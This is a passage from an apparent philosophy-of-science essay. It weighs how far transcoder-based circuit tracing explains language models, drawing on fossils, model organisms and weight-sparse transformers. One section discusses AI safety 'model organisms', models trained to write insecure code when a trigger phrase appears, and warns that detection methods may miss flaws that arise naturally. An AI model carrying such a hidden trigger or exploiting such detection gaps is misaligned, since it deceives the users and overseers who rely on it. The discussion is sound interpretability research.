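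Palaeontologists can correct the fossil record for some of its biases because they know what causes them. Bokulich explains in *Using Models to Correct Data* that soft-bodied animals rarely fossilise, erosion and heat destroy many fossils that do form, and collectors have found most of the known ones in Europe and North America. Suppose two related groups split from a common ancestor, and the oldest known fossils are 100 million years old for one and 80 million for the other. Both lineages began at the split, so the second must also be at least 100 million years old. The corrected record therefore includes it for the 20 million years before its oldest known fossil.

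This correction is also biased, because it often moves the start of a lineage back but rarely moves its end forward. It can therefore make a sudden mass extinction look like the end of a long decline. Palaeontologists tested the correction on simulated histories of life in which they knew the true diversity. The corrected record was better than the raw one in most of the simulations, but it was unreliable just before a mass extinction.

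Toy networks with known mechanisms serve the same purpose for transcoders. Bokulich regards success in a simulation as a minimum requirement, since a method that fails in a simple case is unlikely to do better in a complicated one. That reasoning is less secure for CLTs, because the simple case was in one respect the harder test. The lookup table in the XOR network was possible because there were only 16 inputs.

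Bokulich also argues that scientists should judge data by whether they are good enough for a particular purpose. The raw fossil record was good enough to reveal the five largest mass extinctions, but not to settle whether the dinosaurs were already declining before the asteroid struck. A CLT can likewise be good enough to find which words in a prompt mattered, but not to count the steps between them.

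Wallis (2026) objects in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* that this standard can be hard to apply when one group produces the data and another uses them. Circuit tracing has this division of labour, since many researchers download transcoders that others trained. People who train a transcoder on mostly English text can't know that someone will later use it to compare languages.

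Technicians also prepare fossils before anyone studies them. Bokulich draws on the work of Caitlin Wylie, who observed technicians removing rock from around fossil bones. Bone and rock often look alike, so the technicians have to decide where one ends and the other begins. Wylie reports a joke in one museum laboratory that a slip of the tool could lead to the "discovery" of a new species. Researchers make similar decisions when they prune a graph and merge its features into supernodes. Unlike a technician who has cut away bone, a researcher can always restore the deleted nodes, and publishing the full graph would let others prune it differently.

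Another philosopher, Alison Wylie, stresses that material remains can keep contradicting what archaeologists expect. Circuit tracing can also surprise its users, as Haiku's planned rhymes did. But researchers train the transcoder themselves, unlike archaeologists, who don't make the pottery they dig up. An unexpected feature may therefore come from the transcoder's training rather than from the model being studied.

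Measurements of many kinds depend on a similar conversion. Bokulich, in *Towards a Taxonomy of the Model-Ladenness of Data*, notes that instruments often measure a proxy, something related to the quantity of interest, as a thermometer measures the height of a mercury column. To find the depth of an underground layer, geophysicists send down a sound wave and time the echo:

depth = speed of sound in the rock × time / 2

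The echo time alone doesn't determine how deep a layer is. If the echo takes 2 seconds, the layer is 2 km down if the wave travels at 2 km per second, and 3 km down if it travels at 3 km per second. Geophysicists estimate the speed from a model of the rock layers, partly using samples from boreholes, and extend the estimate to places where nobody has drilled.

A feature's activation is a proxy in the same sense. To infer from a feature's activation of 3 that the model represents Texas, researchers must assume something about how the feature relates to the model. Interventions, like boreholes, test that assumption at a few places, and researchers then assume it holds for the rest of the graph.

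Climate scientists face the same problem when they estimate the temperature of ancient seas from the oxygen in fossil shells, a method described in *Stable isotopes in unstable times*. They need a formula relating the share of heavy oxygen in a shell to the temperature of the water where it formed. *Paleoclimate Proxy Data* (2022) recommends processing such data in several defensible ways and keeping all the results. The equivalent in circuit tracing would be to check each claim with several transcoders, although they may all be wrong in the same way.

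### Model organisms

Biologists experiment on many species, but Ankeny and Leonelli (2020) argue that only some of these are model organisms. In 2011 they defined model organisms as non-human species that scientists study extensively in the hope that the results will apply to other organisms, especially more complex ones (quoted in the Big Biology podcast episode *Life in the lab*). They distinguish a model organism's representational scope, the range of species to which its results extend, from its target, the phenomenon it helps to explain. In early work on fruit flies, for example, the target was heredity and the scope may have been all species that reproduce sexually.

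The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) adds that, on this account, a model organism also needs a community of researchers with shared tools and methods. By these criteria, GPT-2 small is interpretability's model organism. Many groups have studied it with shared tools, and they hope their findings will apply to larger models. A replacement model has a much narrower scope. It stands for one language model, and the local version stands for that model on a single prompt.

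The encyclopedia also distinguishes exemplars, which represent a whole class, from surrogates, which substitute for a specific target. An exemplar can represent its class only if the class is uniform enough. A surrogate has to respond to manipulation as its target would, and perturbation experiments test whether a replacement model does.

Levy and Currie, in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, ask what justifies the inference from a model organism to other species. They contrast it with theoretical modelling, using an example from the 1920s. Fishing in the Adriatic had nearly stopped during the First World War, and afterwards predatory fish made up a larger share of the population. The mathematician Vito Volterra explained this with two equations, here in their modern form:

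dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

V is the number of prey and P the number of predators. Prey multiply at rate r, predators die at rate m, and a and b describe how often predators catch prey and how well they turn it into offspring. The two populations rise and fall around the values at which both equations equal zero:

P = r/a

V = m/(ab)

Fishing that removes a fraction f of both populations lowers r by f and raises m by f. With r = 1, m = 0.5, a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, the model gives 10 predators and 10 prey without fishing, and 8 predators and 14 prey when f is 0.2. Ending the fishing therefore helps the predators, as the catches had shown. Volterra had written down his assumptions, so he knew which ones produced this result and could ask whether real fish met them.

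Levy and Currie argue that biologists treat the fruit fly, which nobody designed in this way, as a specimen from a wider class, and need some reason to think it representative. Circumstantial evidence can be one such reason. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley studied a giant nerve fibre of the squid and worked out how nerve cells produce electrical signals. They suggested that the mechanism might be the same in many other animals, because sodium and potassium had similar effects on nerve and muscle in those animals.

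The other reason is common descent. Nobody has measured the metabolism of a live colossal squid, which weighs around half a ton and lives in deep water. Biologists estimated it from smaller relatives, assuming that the species all inherited a similar metabolism from a common ancestor. Their estimate suggested that the colossal squid needs little food and waits for its prey instead of chasing it.

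These justifications can fail if a trait has changed since two lineages split. Bacteria also pass genes to unrelated bacteria, which makes it harder to infer from one species what another has inherited. Scientists may choose species that are unusually easy to keep in a laboratory and therefore unrepresentative.

Philosophers still debate this account. In *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations*, Sartori (2023) argues that model organisms do represent their targets, and that an inference is justified if an appropriate mapping translates the organism's properties into those of the target. According to the encyclopedia, this view requires scientists to justify the mapping case by case, because an organism's general reputation can't support a specific claim. The same rule is sensible for transcoders. The successful swap from Texas to California is evidence for the Texas features, but not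 for every other feature in the same dictionary.

A replacement model doesn't fit well into either of Levy and Currie's categories. It isn't a theoretical model like Volterra's, because its mechanism comes from training and researchers have to discover it afterwards. It isn't a specimen either, because its transcoder was trained separately to predict the outputs of the underlying model's MLPs, which were themselves trained to predict text. It does inherit the underlying model's attention layers unchanged, but attribution graphs take the attention patterns as given.

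Convergent evolution is a closer comparison. Currie discusses the kiwi, a nocturnal bird that relies on smell and touch more than sight, as some nocturnal mammals do. The kiwi did not inherit this from an ancestor it shares with them, but both had to find food on a dark forest floor. Convergence supports conclusions about what a trait is for, but two solutions to one problem can have very different structures, as the wings of birds and insects do. A transcoder and an MLP likewise have to turn the same inputs into the same outputs. They match much more exactly than anything evolution produces, but the match only shows that they perform the same task, and their internal structures may still differ.

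### The extrapolator's circle

Common descent doesn't guarantee that a particular result carries over from one species to another. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews a book by the philosopher Daniel Steel that examines this problem through aflatoxins, poisons that mould produces on food. They cause cancer in rats but had no such effect in mice, and humans are related to both. The extrapolator's circle is that a scientist seems to need to know how aflatoxins affect humans to decide which animal is the better guide, but would then no longer need the animals.

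Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, states the problem more generally. Suppose X causes Y in one population by way of Z. To apply this to a second population, researchers might check that X causes Z and Z causes Y there. But then they have shown that X causes Y in the second population without using the first.

Steel's answer is to compare only the stages where an important difference is likely, preferably late ones that any effect has to pass through. The first stage of aflatoxin metabolism is similar in mice, rats and humans. In the second stage, only mice neutralise the poison very effectively. In rats, the poison also binds to DNA and causes a particular kind of mutation, which researchers observed in human cells in the laboratory. The rat was therefore the better model, and nobody had to trace the whole process in a living person.

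The circle seems to be a problem for replacement models as well. A researcher would already have to know the underlying model's mechanism to know that a replacement model shares it. Steel's remedy is of limited help because it addresses a different question. If scientists want to know whether aflatoxins cause cancer, an early difference between rats and humans doesn't matter as long as the late stages are alike. Researchers use circuit tracing to learn how a prompt leads to an answer, so early differences matter to them. The CLT for the XOR network, for example, matched the outputs of both layers perfectly but left out the step between them.

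The better solution is to experiment on the target itself. Scientists use rats because they can't feed aflatoxins to people, but researchers can alter a language model as they please. The difficulty is deciding what to alter. If 1,000 units are active on a prompt, there are 499,500 pairs that might be connected, and far more possible chains. A graph from the replacement model can suggest a few dozen to test. Confirming a suggestion takes much less work than finding it, so the replacement model is useful even though the final evidence comes from the original.

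Khosrowi distinguishes attributing an effect that has already occurred in the target from predicting the effect of an untried intervention there, and argues that Steel's method is unlikely to help much with prediction in economics. Explaining why Haiku wrote "rabbit" is attribution, while claiming that it will plan its rhymes in other poems is prediction. Unlike economists predicting the effect of a future policy, researchers can check this prediction on any poem they think of, but not on every poem that users will request.

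### Weight-sparse transformers

If transcoders are poor specimens, researchers could study real language models that are easier to read. One example is Korznikov and colleagues' story model, in which few neurons are active at once. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections instead in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

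The researchers chose 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it well, holding everything else at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predict code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the model needed it.

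In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The first MLP layer contains a neuron that detects quotation marks and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Unlike an attribution graph, it shows why the head attends where it does, and it has no error nodes.

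A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. The researchers saw that such a method should make specific mistakes. With a threshold of 0.15, for example:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model closes | Correct |
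|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One | One |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two | Two |
| Simple list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two | One |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One | Two |

The model did make both mistakes. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they average brackets too. A good specimen should lead researchers in this way from its mechanism to an unexpected fact about other members of the class. The evidence is still indirect, since a dense model could fail on long lists for another reason.

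*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) went further and tried to interpret weights one at a time. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models.

Compute and researcher time limit this approach. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an equally capable dense one, and they don't expect the method to produce interpretable versions of the most advanced models. They propose a series of "interpretable model organisms" up to the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020. Larger models may use the same kinds of circuit, but they may also do things no model of that size can. The easiest circuits took about a day of a researcher's time each, and some of the others were only partly interpretable.

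Gao and colleagues also tried to connect a sparse model to a particular dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark instead of a double one. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect.

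Once bridged, a model organism becomes another surrogate trained to match its target under pressure to be sparse, so it too could match by the wrong mechanism. Its advantage over a replacement model is that its attention layers are also readable. So far, though, the evidence for the bridges comes from two simple tasks.

### Models trained to have a flaw

In AI safety, "model organism" often means a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a flaw, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. *On model organisms*, an essay by a member of Arcadia Impact's alignment team, advises researchers to be clear about what they are studying. They might use an ordinary commercial model to learn about language models in general, alter a model to show what the alteration does, or study a model because it has a particular property.

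The mice in the resin-casting study are a biological counterpart of the last kind, since a mutation gives them a form of muscular dystrophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that an animal with the right symptoms can be useful in medical research even if it doesn't reproduce the cause of the disease. Similarly, a flaw that researchers quickly train into an AI model may have a simpler mechanism than one that develops by itself, so a method that detects the first could miss the second.

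Such a model could still help test circuit tracing. If a certain phrase makes the model write insecure code, a good graph should lead from the phrase to the code. The test is less strict than one with a hand-built network, because the researchers know what they trained the model to do but not how it does it.

### Explaining one model with another

The stand-ins differ in what connects them to their originals, and therefore in how the connection can fail:

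| Stand-in | Link to the original | What can break it | How researchers can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resin cast | Contact with the vessel walls | Shrinkage; vessels the resin can't enter | Measure the resin in real vessels |
| Fossil record | Causal chain from animal to rock | Decay, erosion, uneven collecting | Simulate histories with known diversity |
| Model organism | Common descent; similar basic processes | Traits that changed after the lineages split | Compare key stages in both species |
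| Weight-sparse model | Similar design, training and behaviour | Circuits that dense models don't share | Test its predictions on dense models |
| Replacement model | Training to match each MLP's output | Pressure for sparsity; unusual inputs | Intervene in the underlying model |

Some researchers reject in principle the practice described in the last row. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) criticises people in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice for using models that nobody understands and then trying to explain them. She argues that this is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm, and that people should use interpretable models in the first place.

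When a second model is used to explain a first, it is wrong about the first wherever the two disagree. If they never disagreed, people could use the second model instead. Even when the two agree, the second can give the wrong reason for a decision. Suppose a bank's model refuses loans to people in certain postcodes, and a simple second model refuses them to people with low incomes. If the people with low incomes mostly live in those postcodes, the two models will nearly always agree. An applicant who asks why they were refused will then be told it was their income, when it was their address.

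Researchers who trace circuits can answer this better than the bank can, because a replacement model has to match the output of every MLP layer, while the bank's second model has to match only the final decision. They can also intervene, as the bank could by changing the postcode on an application, leaving the income alone and seeing whether the decision changes. The swap from Texas to California was a test of this kind. But matching every layer was not enough in the toy networks, and researchers have tested only a small share of the arrows in their graphs.

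Rudin's alternative is also less practical here. An interpretable model may be good enough for loan decisions, but nobody has built one that matches a leading language model, and the amount of compute needed for weight-sparse training suggests that this won't change soon. That is a reason to keep using imperfect explanations for research, but it doesn't make them more accurate, so her objection still applies when someone wants to use a graph to certify that a model is safe. Gao and colleagues raise a similar worry about circuits built from learned features, which "may reflect the chosen abstractions in addition to the model's true mechanisms".

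Such cases involve what the philosopher Emily Sullivan calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is supposed to explain. Sullivan argued that when scientists use neural networks to study the world, link uncertainty limits their understanding more than the networks' complexity does. On this view, a network that nobody can interpret may still help to explain a disease if good independent evidence shows that it responds to real signs of the disease.

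By contrast, a replacement model is much easier to read than the underlying model, but this does not reduce link uncertainty. A cleaner graph, better labels or fewer nodes help researchers understand the replacement model, but only evidence from the underlying model can show that their understanding applies to that model too. Link uncertainty also varies within a graph, because arrows that researchers have tested are better supported than untested ones.

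### A source of hypotheses

One response is to use the replacement model only to generate hypotheses. Anthropic's researchers describe their graphs as sources of hypotheses, which they then test in the underlying model. If the tests provide the evidence, the replacement model's faithfulness may not matter.

When biologists find a gene in a model organism, they sometimes just look for it in another species. Levy and Currie say the first species then serves only as "a guide for what to look for", so nobody has to assume that the two are alike. Currie similarly defends speculation in the historical sciences, arguing that a hypothesis can be valuable for the research it leads to even if it is probably false.

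A guide can also be wrong most of the time and still save a great deal of work. Suppose that 500 of the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 active units have an important connection. A researcher who tests pairs at random will need about 1,000 attempts on average to find one. With a graph that is right about one suggestion in five, the researcher will need only five.

This defence works only for the parts that researchers test. A typical diagram has dozens of arrows, but a paper may report interventions on only a few groups of features. If the paper then describes the whole diagram as the model's mechanism, its claims about the untested arrows still depend on the replacement model's fidelity.

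The tests aren't fully independent of the replacement model, since researchers usually intervene by changing one of its transcoder features. If that feature mixes two concepts, the result can be confusing even if the hypothesis is right.

Testing also can't recover mechanisms that the replacement model missed. Suppose a model answers 50 questions by direct association and 50 in several steps. A CLT reveals the right mechanism for 40 of the first group and 10 of the second, and suggests a false one for the rest. Perfect tests would reject the 50 false suggestions and confirm the 50 true ones. Only 10 of the confirmed explanations would involve several steps, so researchers who generalised from them would estimate that the model reasons in steps on 20 per cent of the questions, when it does so on half.

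A low-fidelity guide can therefore be enough to show that a mechanism exists. To estimate how common the mechanism is, or to conclude that a model lacks it, researchers also need to know what kinds of mechanism the guide tends to miss.
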